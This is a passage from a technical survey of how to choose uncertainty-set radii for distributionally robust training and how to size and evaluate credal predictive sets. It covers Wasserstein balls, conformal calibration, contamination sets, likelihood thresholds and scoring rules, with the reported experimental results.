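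Part of that objection does not apply to a test on damaged images of blood cells. As the damage worsened, accuracy fell sharply, but the sets from the existing methods barely widened, while those from local evidence grew along with the errors. The sets from local evidence still depend on the trained network's features, so if the network places an unfamiliar image close to training images, the evidence will be high and the set narrow.

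## Choosing the radius of an uncertainty set

Worst-case training needs a number that limits the adversary, such as δ for CVaR or ρ for a ball around the training data. If the limit is too tight, the set excludes the distribution the network will encounter in deployment. If it is too loose, the network loses accuracy because it is trained to handle distributions that will never occur. An engineer usually has to choose the number before seeing any deployment data.

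### The coverage guarantee

Let P* be the distribution of future data, 𝒰 an uncertainty set computed from past data, and θ̂ the trained parameters. Suppose 𝒰 contains P* with probability at least 1 − β. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\big[\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)\big]\ \le\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The set 𝒰 contains P* with probability at least 1 − β. When it does, the maximum on the right is at least as large as the expected loss under P*, because P* is one of the distributions over which the maximum is taken.

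Guo (2026) points out in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* that the argument does not require a ball centred on the training data. The centre can be another model's forecast, as long as the radius is at least the distance from that forecast to P*. The proof also assumes nothing about how training found θ̂, so it holds even for a network stuck in a poor local minimum. But it needs the true maximum loss over the ball, and the loss that an adversary finds for a neural network may be too low to serve as a bound.

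The set of all distributions also satisfies the guarantee, but its bound is useless, so a good radius is the smallest one for which the guarantee still holds. Suppose the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, and the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit. If the ball contains the true distribution P*, every distribution in the ball is within 2ρ of P*, because both are within ρ of the centre. Any network's worst-case loss then exceeds its true expected loss by at most 2Lρ. If training reaches the minimum worst-case loss, the trained network's expected loss is therefore within 2Lρ of the best possible.

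### Covering the whole distribution

A concentration inequality gives a radius without any tuning. For n independent examples of d numbers each, and a distribution without heavy tails, the Wasserstein ball around the data contains P* with probability 1 − β if n is large enough and

$$\rho = \left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max\{d,2\}},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on d and on the tails. Above two dimensions the radius thus shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. The table gives this factor alone, without the constants.

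| Examples | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data at d = 10 and about 10³⁰ times as much at d = 100. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so d = 3,072, and with 50,000 images the factor n^(-1/d) is still above 0.99. The formula therefore can't be used to set the radius for an image classifier. Guo notes that it is pessimistic because it ignores the shape of the actual data.

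### Protecting the decision instead

A ball that contains P* bounds every expected loss at once, but the guarantee requires a bound on only one. The set can be much smaller if it only has to bound that one loss.

Robust Wasserstein profile inference, which Blanchet, Kang and Murthy published in 2019, uses the smallest ball that contains at least one distribution with the same best decision as P*. Suppose the decision is to guess the mean of d measurements under squared error, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. The best guess under any distribution is its mean, so the ball only has to contain some distribution with the true mean. Shifting every data point by the gap between the sample mean and the true mean produces such a distribution, and no smaller average movement can. With n examples, the gap, and therefore the radius, is about √(d/n), so quadrupling the data halves it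 in any dimension. For 100 measurements and 10,000 examples, the radius is about 0.1.

Likelihood arguments lead to divergence balls with the same rate. With ρ = 2.7/n, the worst case over a χ² ball, mean + √(ρ · variance), equals the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations divided by √n, which is the usual upper 95 per cent confidence bound for a mean. For 10,000 losses with the same mean (0.60) and standard deviation (0.67) as the earlier eight, the bound would be 0.611. The ball contains only reweightings of the training examples, so its coverage of a continuous P* is zero at any sample size, but the bound still holds in about 95 per cent of samples.

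This calculation applies to one fixed network. Training picks a network because its losses on the data are low, so the bound has to hold for all candidate networks together, which can require a much wider margin for a large network. Such a radius is also specific to one task, so the engineer has to recompute it if the loss function changes.

### Validation data

In practice, many engineers try several radii and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This method needs no constants and works with any network, but it selects the right radius only if the held-out data differ from the training data in the way that future data will. In Michel and colleagues' tests on film reviews, for example, selecting by average accuracy kept a network with zero accuracy on the worst group.

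Engineers can imitate a shift by choosing how to split off the held-out data. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) uses house prices from eastern California to train a model intended to work in the west of the state. It divides the eastern data into geographic blocks and tests each setting on blocks that the model has not seen. This estimates how well a model carries over from one eastern area to another, but it is informative about the west only if the west differs from the east in ways similar to how eastern areas differ from each other.

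### Learned radii and conformal calibration

A radius can also come from a model that predicts how far the centre is from the truth. Guo trains one on many separate tasks, then corrects it by *split-conformal calibration*:

1. Fit a predictor of the distance between centre and truth on one group of tasks.
2. On T further tasks, measure the true distance and subtract the prediction.
3. Sort these T errors and take the one in position (T + 1)(1 − β), rounded up.
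4. For a new task, add this error to the predicted distance and use the sum as the radius.

If the new task is *exchangeable* with the T calibration tasks, meaning that every order of the T + 1 tasks is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 errors. The uncertainty set with this radius therefore contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. Step 2 requires the true distributions, which are known in simulations but not in ordinary applications.

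Guo tested the method on two kinds of simulated problem. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing demand. Its 25,000 test tasks covered five types of demand and five sample sizes. In the portfolio problem, which had 4,000 test tasks, an investor divides money among five assets. The target coverage, meaning the percentage of sets that contain the true distribution, was 95 per cent. The table gives the actual coverage, the average radius, and the average amount by which the newsvendor's cost exceeded the lowest possible cost.

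| Set | Newsvendor: coverage | Radius | Excess cost | Portfolio: coverage | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the data, bootstrap radius | 91.1 | 6.5 | 0.68 | 0.0 | 0.03 |
| Learned centre, learned radius | 95.6 | 10.0 | 1.22 | 80.9 | 0.13 |
| Learned centre, calibrated radius | 95.5 | 10.0 | 1.22 | 95.3 | 0.14 |
| Learned centre, fixed radius | 99.1 | 26.6 | 1.22 | 100.0 | 1.12 |

In the portfolio problem, calibration raised coverage to the target with a radius one eighth the size of the fixed one. In the newsvendor problem, calibration changed almost nothing because the learned radius already gave enough coverage, and the simple bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) gave a smaller radius and a lower cost. Better coverage did not improve the decisions in either problem. The worst-case cost of every possible newsvendor order is its average cost plus 4 times the radius, so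 the same order is best for every radius. The higher excess cost in the last three rows must therefore come from the learned centre. The radius does affect the portfolio choice, but the average excess loss was still about 0.0033 for all four methods.

None of the bootstrap sets contained the true distribution of returns, hence the zero in the table, yet the bound on the expected loss held in all the portfolio tests. A set can therefore give a valid bound on the expected loss without containing the true distribution. The portfolio coverage figures are rough because Guo had to approximate the distances, and in ten cases with an exact answer the approximation was off by 25 per cent on average.

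Centring the uncertainty set on a learned forecast introduces another error, because the optimisation uses a finite list of simulated cases instead of the full forecast. The distance from the list to the forecast adds to the distance from the forecast to the truth. With a fixed radius and as many simulated cases as data points, coverage on the newsvendor problem was 87.5 per cent. Using ten times as many cases raised it to 94.2 per cent, still below the target.

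The 95.5 per cent coverage in the table is also an average over very different tasks. For individual combinations of demand type and sample size, coverage ranged from 84.4 to 98.3 per cent. Simeone distinguishes average coverage from coverage in each observed situation, and conformal methods guarantee only the average. They also need at least 19 calibration tasks for a target of 95 per cent. Guo had only 12 in a test on real stock returns. The method sets the radius from the calibration error ranked 13 × 0.95, rounded up to 13, but there were only 12 errors, so the calibrated radius was infinite.

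### Correcting the shape before the size

If a forecasting model's family does not include P*, refitting the model makes its forecast converge to the wrong distribution. A ball around the forecast can then contain P* only if its radius is at least the distance from that distribution to P*. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, remove this lower bound for outcomes that are single numbers. They keep the forecasting model unchanged and use held-out data to learn where it puts too much or too little probability.

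Suppose the model's median forecast for a power cut is 10 hours, but 70 per cent of such power cuts last less than 10 hours. The true 70th percentile is then 10 hours, so the correction moves the model's 70th percentile to 10 and treats all other percentiles the same way. Zhou and colleagues apply this map to every distribution in the ball, which shifts the centre and also stretches or compresses the set around it. With probability 1 − α the corrected set contains P* if the radius is

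$$\rho = (b-a)\left[r_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right],$$

where outcomes lie between a and b, m is the number of simulated cases and $r_n$ bounds the error in the learned correction. For outcomes between 0 and 48 hours, α = 0.1 and 10,000 simulated cases, the second term contributes about 0.65 hours. Both terms go to zero with more data and more simulation. The exact $r_n$ is unknown, and they propose to estimate it by refitting the correction on resampled data.

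Four simulated problems used a simple regression with normally distributed errors as the forecasting model. When the true distribution had only shifted, refitting the model eventually did about as well as the correction. When it had uneven variance, a heavy tail or a rare group of very high outcomes, refitting could not make the model fit, and the correction led to lower losses. Changing the shape helped most with the rare high outcomes, where moving only the centre did clearly worse.

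They also planned repair capacity using the records of an electricity company in Indianapolis. A regression fitted to data from 2014–2016 made the forecasts, and each month from January 2017 the program set the radius using data from the previous 12 months, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. Over most of the period, losses were lower and steadier than with a fixed model or regular refitting. These are small decision problems with regression forecasts, and the method needs an ordering of outcomes that images and text do not have.

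### Radii trained for the decision

A neural network can output the radius and learn from the resulting decisions. In a second paper, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) uses a small two-layer Transformer to produce seven scenarios for the next day from 63 days of returns on 20 American stocks. A further network sets the radius, and a larger radius spreads the money more evenly across the stocks. Training aims for good decisions, a radius near the 90th percentile of the forecast errors, a small radius, and little change from day to day. To keep the radius near that percentile, the loss adds 0.9 for each unit by which the radius falls short of the error and 0.1 for each unit by which it exceeds it.

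Over 515 test days, the learned radius averaged 24.3, against 35.4 for a fixed radius chosen on validation data. Its annual return was slightly lower, at 26.3 per cent against 27.5, and its average loss on the worst 5 per cent of days was almost the same. A portfolio based on the same forecasts but without any robustness lost 25.2 per cent a year, so having a radius mattered far more than adapting it. Training on decisions also made little difference, as the return was 26.2 per cent when Guo left that stage out. When he left out the percentile term, however, the radius fell to 1 and the portfolio lost 10.6 per cent a year.

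The radius covered only 75.5 per cent of the forecast errors, well below the target of 90 per cent, because the other aims favoured a smaller radius. Each error is the distance from the forecast to a single day's returns. Even 90 per cent coverage would not establish the guarantee for expected loss, because covering these errors is different from covering the distribution of returns.

### Contaminated data

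Some shifts are better described by a fraction than by a distance. In *Huber contamination*, future data follow the training distribution except for a fraction ε, which can come from any distribution at all. The worst case puts this fraction where the loss is highest, and if the loss has no upper limit, the objective is infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore confine the adversary to a region that holds most of the data, the *bulk*. If B is the region and $P_B$ the central distribution restricted to it, the worst case is

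$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_B}[\ell]+\varepsilon\max_{z\in B}\ell(z).$$

If the mean loss is 0.60, ε is 0.1 and the highest loss in the region is 5, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.04. The set is a credal set long used in imprecise probability theory, and the formula is its upper expectation.

The data determine the region. Chen and colleagues fit a score on one part of the data, usually the distance from the mean adjusted for spread and correlation. On the other part, with m examples, they choose the cut-off so that the region holds at least 1 − γ of the training distribution with confidence 1 − δ. Here δ is a probability of failure and unrelated to CVaR. This is possible if γ is at least

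$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, a region can be certified at 95 per cent confidence to contain at least 95.7 per cent of the distribution. Certifying 99 per cent requires about 18,400 examples. Contamination outside the region adds another term to the bound on future loss, and that term contains quantities that cannot be determined from the training data.

When predicting house prices, the method had an average error of 107,000 dollars in the west, compared with 123,000 for a Wasserstein ball and 127,000 for ERM. On the worst 2 per cent of houses, the average errors were 239,000, 265,000 and 277,000 dollars, respectively. In a simulated newsvendor problem with five products, the method gave the best balance between average cost and variability when 10 or 20 per cent of test demand came from sudden surges. Without surges, a large ε made the orders too cautious.

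The third test used CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not. Chen and colleagues added contamination to group DRO, so that the adversary can also place a fraction ε of the probability mass anywhere in the bulk of the data. Their method reached 51.6 per cent accuracy in the worst group and 82.8 per cent on average, compared with 45.6 and 77.0 per cent for group DRO and 2.2 and 89.1 per cent for ERM. Group DRO trained only on data from the bulk reached 45.3 per cent in the worst group, so discarding unusual comments does not explain the gain.

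All the prediction models in these tests are linear, including the text classifier, which uses fixed word features. The highest loss in a simple region has a closed form for a linear model, but a deep network would require a search, with the same difficulty as the search for changed inputs in a Wasserstein ball.

### Several training datasets

When data come from several hospitals or years, the uncertainty set can be based on the observed variation between their distributions instead of a chosen distance. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) assumes N training sets, each from a different distribution, and builds a credal set meant to contain the distribution of the next one. One construction fits a distribution to each dataset, forms a contamination set around it with fraction $\varepsilon_i$, and takes the convex hull of all these sets. This construction still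 requires a value for each $\varepsilon_i$, so it replaces one radius with N.

Another construction takes the highest probability that any fitted distribution gives each outcome, then divides these values by the largest of them to get upper probabilities. In an example with four datasets and three outcomes, the highest values are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the upper probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The resulting set is wide because it allows the first outcome a probability of 0.5, although no fitted distribution gives it more than 0.4, and its lower probability for each single outcome is zero.

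A third construction uses the raw frequencies and can produce a set that is too narrow. The lower probability of an outcome is its smallest frequency among the datasets in which it occurs. In one example, the first dataset has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second has six 5s and two 6s. The lower probability of a 4 is therefore 1/3, although the second dataset has no 4s. The second dataset's frequencies lie outside the set, which makes it hard to trust that a third dataset's frequencies would lie inside.

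Caprio and colleagues derive bounds on the expected loss of a trained model when the set contains the new distribution. These bounds include the classical results for a single distribution as special cases. They test some of the bounds on synthetic data but do not train any deep networks.

Combining several data sources can also narrow an uncertainty set. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) treat each source as evidence about the same target distribution, draw an uncertainty set around each and keep only the distributions in all of them. Suppose one source puts the share of night photographs between 5 and 20 per cent and another puts it between 10 and 50. The intersection runs from 10 to 20 per cent and the hull from 5 to 50. The intersection is right if both sources describe the future population, but the hull is safer if each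 describes a different past population. Each source still needs its own radius, and the intersection can be empty if the radii are too small.

Even checking whether several Wasserstein balls intersect is NP-hard in general, so Şen and colleagues compute upper bounds on the worst case. Their bounds also work for neural networks, though training may stop at a local solution. In a test where the only data were noisy averages and histograms, they report that their classifiers had about half the excess loss of classifiers trained on a single source's set.

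### Leaving the level to the user

The person who trains a model often knows less about its future use than the person who runs it. Singh, Chau and Muandet proposed in 2024 to train for all risk levels, so that the user can choose one at deployment. In the day-and-night example, the first network has the lower average loss if fewer than one photograph in seven is taken at night, and the second has the lower average loss if more are. Fixing one radius in training would have left the user with only one of these networks.

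The simplest way to let users choose a level of robustness is to train a separate network for each level, and CreDRO's ensemble already contains five networks trained at different values of δ. A single network can cover a continuous range if it takes the level as an extra input and trains on many levels, but it may perform slightly worse at each level than a network trained only for that level. Users still have to judge how different the new data will be, but they can use local knowledge, such as how many of a hospital's patients are children.

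### Shifts that past data do not contain

Past data alone cannot guarantee that a finite radius will cover future data. Suppose two hospitals have identical past data, but next year one keeps its scanner and the other buys a model that nobody has used before. Any rule that computes a radius from the past data gives both hospitals the same number, even though images from the new scanner may lie at any distance from the old ones. More past data would not help, because the hospitals differ only in what comes later. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues state that training data alone cannot identify the true level of contamination, and they treat ε as a budget for protection.

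Conformal calibration avoids this problem only by assuming exchangeability, and a new kind of scanner breaks that assumption. Guo measured the effect in simulated portfolio tasks, using a neural network that forecasts returns from market conditions. The target was again 95 per cent, and coverage was 94.7 per cent when market conditions were similar to those in training. Coverage fell to 91.0 per cent when the values describing those conditions were below the training range, to 76.2 when they were above it, and to 19.4 when the simulation was designed to break the model's assumptions. A calibrated set that ignored market conditions stayed closer to the target in these last three cases, with coverage of 95.5, 95.5 and 68.9 per cent.

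Feedback after deployment can correct a radius. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, a radius calibrated once covered the truth 59.3 per cent of the time. A radius that grew after misses and shrank after successes reached 94.9 per cent, but it took 123 observations to recover from the change. During those observations, the only protection is the radius chosen in advance. An engineer can at least show what that choice assumes by plotting the worst-case loss against the radius. Users can then see how large a shift the network could take before its loss became unacceptable.

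## Choosing and checking the size of a predictive set

The radius of an uncertainty set has to cover future data that nobody has seen. The width of a predictive set is harder to check, because even after someone has labelled an image, its true label distribution remains unknown. Write p*(x) for this distribution and 𝒞(x) for the predicted set. Coverage is then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{p^*(x)\in\mathcal{C}(x)\}\big],$$

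the share of inputs whose set contains the true distribution. The whole simplex always has a coverage of 1, so a test also needs a measure of size. Löhr and colleagues use the distance between the upper and lower probability, averaged over labels and inputs.

Ordinary data contain one label per image, which isn't enough to compute coverage. Suppose a classifier gives label A a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 for each of 1,000 images, and 700 of them turn out to be A. If the true probability is 0.7 for every image, every set contains it. If it is 1 for half the images and 0.4 for the other half, about 700 will again be A, but none of the sets contains the true probability. The labels can't distinguish these cases unless some other feature of the images separates the two halves. Engineers therefore either derive the width from a statistical argument or collect many labels for each image.

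### A threshold on likelihood

CreRL and decalibration both use a statistical argument about which models the training data rule out. Let L(h) be the probability that a model h gives to all the training labels together. Its *relative likelihood* and the set of plausible models are

$$\gamma(h)=\frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'}L(h')},\qquad \mathcal{H}_\alpha=\{h:\gamma(h)\ge\alpha\}.$$

The predictive set for an input consists of the forecasts of all models in $\mathcal{H}_\alpha$, usually enlarged to a box. Raising α can only remove models, so the sets are nested, and Hofman and colleagues show that none of the box's intervals widens. At α = 1 only the best-fitting model is left and the set is a single point. As α approaches 0, the set grows to include the forecasts of every model that gives the training labels nonzero probability.

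Löhr and colleagues illustrate this with ten tosses of a fair coin, six of which came up heads. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6. The true value, 0.5, has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes it and a threshold of 0.8 includes it.

A theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938 converts the threshold into a confidence level. Near its peak, the logarithm of the likelihood is roughly a parabola. If θ̂ is the best fit, θ* the true value and σ the standard error of θ̂, then

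$$-2\ln\gamma(\theta^*)\approx\Big(\frac{\hat\theta-\theta^*}{\sigma}\Big)^2.$$

With enough data, the fraction in brackets is approximately a standard normal variable Z. The set contains θ* exactly when γ(θ*) ≥ α, so its coverage is about the probability that |Z| is at most $\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}$. The table lists this approximation for the coin, along with the exact coverage for ten tosses of a fair coin.

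| α | Set after six heads in ten | Coverage by Wilks' theorem | Exact coverage, ten tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 35% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.77 | 76% | 66% |
| 0.147 | 0.30 to 0.85 | 95% | 89% |

A high threshold α, such as 0.9, gives low coverage. With d parameters, the right-hand side becomes the sum of the squares of d normal variables, so the same α gives less coverage as d grows. Coverage of 95 per cent requires α = 0.147 for one parameter, 0.05 for two and about 0.0001 for ten.

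### Why the theorem does not apply to large networks

Wilks' theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow. It also assumes that one parameter setting, inside the allowed range, produces the true distribution, and that the likelihood has a single smooth peak near it. Large networks do not meet these conditions. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged, so many settings fit equally well. The likelihood is also flat in some directions instead of curved like a parabola. Networks often have far more parameters than training examples. If the theorem did hold for a ResNet50's 25.6 million parameters, 95 per cent coverage would need an α of about $e^{-12{,}800{,}000}$.

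The most damaging problem is that a large network can memorise its training labels. Suppose each of 50,000 images has two possible labels, one with a true probability of 0.99. The true distribution gives the observed labels a log-likelihood of about −2,800, while a network that has memorised them gets close to 0. The true distribution's relative likelihood is then about $e^{-2800}$, so any threshold an engineer might choose excludes it.

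The CreRL experiments show some of these effects. At α = 1 the predictive set should be a single point, but its average width was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on a medical image dataset. Networks that fit the training labels about equally well still disagreed about new images.

At α = 0.2, one of the CreRL networks classified 49 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.5 per cent for the reference network. Over 50,000 training labels, a likelihood ratio of 0.2 corresponds to a difference in average loss of ln 5/50,000, or 0.00003, which is too small to explain the gap in accuracy. The program must have measured the ratio on another scale, probably per example, so a confidence level computed from the stated α would be meaningless.

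The size of CreRL's sets also depends on the number of networks and how strongly each is initially biased towards one label. On ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, adding networks changed the balance between coverage and width until there were about 20. A stronger initial bias increased coverage. When the bias was 500 instead of the usual 100, high values of α gave larger sets than low ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Löhr and colleagues suspect that some networks no longer reached their target likelihood. Wang and colleagues object that CreRL has no clear criterion for choosing α.

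Decalibration comes closer to meeting the conditions of Wilks' theorem, because it keeps the network fixed and shifts one score at a time. If the network had been trained on other data, and its forecasts were wrong only by a constant shift in one label's score, the theorem would apply to that shift, and α = 0.5 would again mean a coverage of about 76 per cent. But Hofman and colleagues compute the shifts on the training data, which the network has already fitted, and a real network's errors differ from image to image.

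### Calibration against many annotators

If many people label the same image, the distribution of their votes can be used in place of the true one. Split-conformal calibration can then set the size of predictive sets, much as it set Guo's radii. Here the errors it ranks are the distances between the network's forecasts and the vote distributions on images held out from training. For a new image, the set contains every distribution within the calibrated distance of the forecast.

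With 99 calibration images and a target coverage of 90 per cent, the program uses the 90th smallest distance. If this distance is 0.15 in total variation and the forecast is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the probability of the first label ranges from 0.55 to 0.85. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its vote distribution lies in the set with at least 90 per cent probability. The guarantee holds for any network with any number of parameters, but a poor network gets larger sets. Löhr and colleagues credit Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) with conformal credal sets that have such a validity guarantee. They left the method out of their comparison because its calibration step needs label distributions, which their own method does not need.

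The guarantee again holds only on average. With a plain distance, as here, every image gets the same radius, so the sets may be too wide for easy images and too narrow for hard ones. *probly* measures a similar gap for conformal sets of labels, which should contain the correct label 90 per cent of the time. On a dataset of mouse-bone images, the standard method achieved 90.0 per cent on average. But when the votes served as the true distribution, only 74.2 per cent of the individual sets contained at least 90 per cent of the probability. The best of the four methods raised this to 78.9 per cent, with sets averaging 1.8 labels instead of 1.5.

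Using votes as the truth also means that the coverage guarantee applies only to the votes, and that calibration widens the set to allow for sampling noise. Suppose the true probability of label A is 0.7 and 51 people vote. The share of votes for A then has a standard error of 0.064, so even a network that predicted the exact probability would need an interval from about 0.57 to 0.83 to cover 95 per cent of the vote shares. With 100 votes, the standard error falls to 0.046.

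A second difference would remain even with more votes. If a photograph of a cat is so blurred that 30 per cent of people choose "dog", the votes converge on 70/30, although the animal is certainly a cat. *probly* calls the votes a "reasonable proxy" for the true distribution and treats the annotators as part of the process that generates the labels, so the target is the label that a random annotator would give. This suits a dataset whose training labels come from the same kind of annotator, but a hospital usually wants to know what disease the patient has.

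### Coverage and width on three datasets

Löhr and colleagues compared credal methods on three datasets with many annotators. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, from 2,571 online workers. QualityMRI contains 310 magnetic-resonance images, with radiologists' quality ratings reduced to two labels. Each method used 20 networks. The table gives coverage in per cent, followed by the average interval width.

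| Method | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10H | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreRL, α = 0.2 | 85.1 / 0.69 | 75.4 / 0.23 | 79.6 / 0.74 |
| CreRL, α = 0.4 | 70.7 / 0.64 | 68.0 / 0.18 | 74.7 / 0.71 |
| CreRL, α = 0.6 | 55.9 / 0.51 | 63.4 / 0.14 | 67.7 / 0.64 |
| CreRL, α = 0.8 | 41.0 / 0.37 | 58.1 / 0.11 | 61.3 / 0.58 |
| CreRL, α = 1 | 24.6 / 0.24 | 49.8 / 0.05 | 50.0 / 0.47 |
| Credal wrapper | 45.3 / 0.39 | 45.0 / 0.04 | 35.5 / 0.39 |
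| Credal ensembling, no trimming | 29.8 / 0.39 | 0.0 / 0.04 | 32.9 / 0.39 |
| Credal Bayesian Deep Learning | 19.5 / 0.35 | 33.1 / 0.13 | 78.0 / 0.82 |
| Credal-set networks | 0.1 / 0.02 | 9.4 / 0.001 | 18.8 / 0.21 |

None of these sets reached 90 per cent coverage on any dataset, except CreRL at α = 0, which reached 100 per cent by predicting the whole simplex for every input. On CIFAR-10H, raising CreRL's coverage from 50 to 75 per cent made the intervals almost five times as wide. Much of the extra width comes from keeping poor networks, including the one with 49 per cent accuracy. Even so, α lets the user choose from a wide range of settings, whereas the credal wrapper and the credal-set networks each have only one.

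The other way to adjust the size is to trim outlying forecasts, which can only lower coverage. When credal ensembling dropped a fifth of the forecasts, its coverage fell from 29.8 to 16.5 per cent on ChaosNLI and from 32.9 to 17.7 per cent on QualityMRI. The average width fell by roughly 0.16 to 0.18.

The QualityMRI results mainly reflect poor networks. Most of the credal wrapper's networks classified between 39 and 46 per cent of the images correctly, worse than guessing between two labels. The coverage of Credal Bayesian Deep Learning had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points between runs.

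Credal ensembling's zero coverage on CIFAR-10H looks odd, because the credal wrapper has the same average width and a coverage of 45 per cent. Credal ensembling forms a hull and the wrapper forms a larger box, but numerical details may matter more than this difference. A softmax output gives every label a positive probability, so neither set can strictly contain a vote distribution in which some label received no votes. Many vote distributions are of this kind, because there are ten labels and most of the images are clear. The box's 45 per cent therefore probably depends on how very small probabilities are rounded, and a different tolerance could change it. On QualityMRI, where the hull and the box are the same interval, the two methods agree to within the variation between runs.

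The benchmark in *probly* repeats the CIFAR-10H comparison and shows the same trade-off, in which higher coverage requires larger sets. The comparison by Löhr and colleagues also suggests that the trade-off varies with the data. CreRL's intervals were much narrower on CIFAR-10H, where the networks were accurate and the annotators mostly agreed. An engineer therefore cannot expect the same value of α to give the same coverage on a different dataset.

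### Detection scores favour other sizes

Without repeated votes, engineers usually check instead how well a model detects images from outside the training data. But tuning for detection can select the setting with the worst coverage. On CIFAR-10, lowering CreRL's α from 1 to 0.2 raised coverage of the vote distributions from 49.8 to 75.4 per cent, but reduced detection AUROC from 94.8 to 58.2 per cent on house numbers and from 88.9 to 69.8 per cent on ImageNet photographs. Löhr and colleagues explain that models with low likelihoods also disagree about familiar images, which makes outside images harder to distinguish.

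Sets of very different sizes can detect out-of-distribution inputs equally well. CreRL at α = 1 and the credal-set networks both scored 91.8 per cent on scenes from Places365. On CIFAR-10H, CreRL's intervals were about fifty times as wide as those of the credal-set networks, and they covered 49.8 per cent of the vote distributions, compared with 9.4 per cent.

In CreDRO, the parameter $\delta_G$ sets the largest shift that any network in the ensemble is trained to handle. Wang and colleagues tested different values of it on ensembles of five networks. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

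| $\delta_G$ | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| 0.7 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 89.6 |
| 0.9 | 96.1 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |

The changes on SVHN were no larger than the variation between runs, and the other columns hardly changed. The spacing of the levels between $\delta_G$ and 1 also made little difference. The SVHN score was 96.6 with even spacing or with more networks near $\delta_G$, and 96.4 with more near 1.

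The widths of the sets changed with $\delta_G$. Wang and colleagues write that smaller values generally give larger sets, as one would expect if the networks train under more varied assumptions. But they give the opposite direction in the caption of their plot, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

They attribute the stable scores to the mix of levels in each ensemble, which makes the choice of any one level less important. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so it would also stay the same if $\delta_G$ widened all the intervals without changing that order. Stable scores are reassuring if the goal is only to flag unusual images, but they give no reason to prefer one $\delta_G$ over another for someone who needs the upper probability of a disease.

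### Why no ordinary score rewards the right set

Single forecasts don't have this problem, because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is a *strictly proper scoring rule* with the sign reversed. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes p expects a higher score from reporting p than from reporting anything else. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.6 expects a score of −0.673 from reporting 0.6 and −0.696 from reporting 0.7.

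In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) look for a rule that does the same for credal sets. Each distribution in a forecaster's set gives its own expected score for a report. One report is clearly better than another only if its expected score is at least as high under every distribution in the set. Often neither report meets this condition, so the forecaster can't choose between them.

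Suppose one forecaster believes that the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7, and another believes that it is exactly 0.6. If a scoring rule always makes honesty the best choice, the first forecaster must expect a higher score from reporting the interval than from reporting 0.6 under every probability in the interval, including 0.6. But under that same probability, the second must expect a higher score from reporting 0.6, so no rule can satisfy both. The argument assumes that the score depends only on the report and the outcome, that honesty is strictly better than every other report, and that a forecaster prefers one report to another only if its expected score is higher under every distribution in the set.

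Singh and colleagues cite impossibility theorems by Seidenfeld and co-workers (2012), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015), and Schoenfield (2017). These theorems cover deterministic scores and include only the forecaster, not the person who will use the forecast. Singh and colleagues obtain the same impossibility when the forecaster and the user do not communicate.

A forecaster could avoid indecision by judging each report by its lowest expected score. With the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes a probability is between 0.6 and 0.8 and one who believes it is between 0.6 and 0.9 would both report 0.6, so the user would not learn the upper bound.

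### A randomly chosen rule

The proposed remedy uses the *aggregation rule* by which the user turns the set into a decision, such as averaging the distributions in the set or picking the worst one. If the user announces this rule in advance, the forecaster can apply it to the scores and is no longer undecided. However, a forecaster who knows the exact rule can still misreport anything about the set that doesn't affect the rule's result. Singh and colleagues therefore let the user announce only a probability distribution over several rules, and prove that a score randomised in this way can be strictly proper for credal sets.

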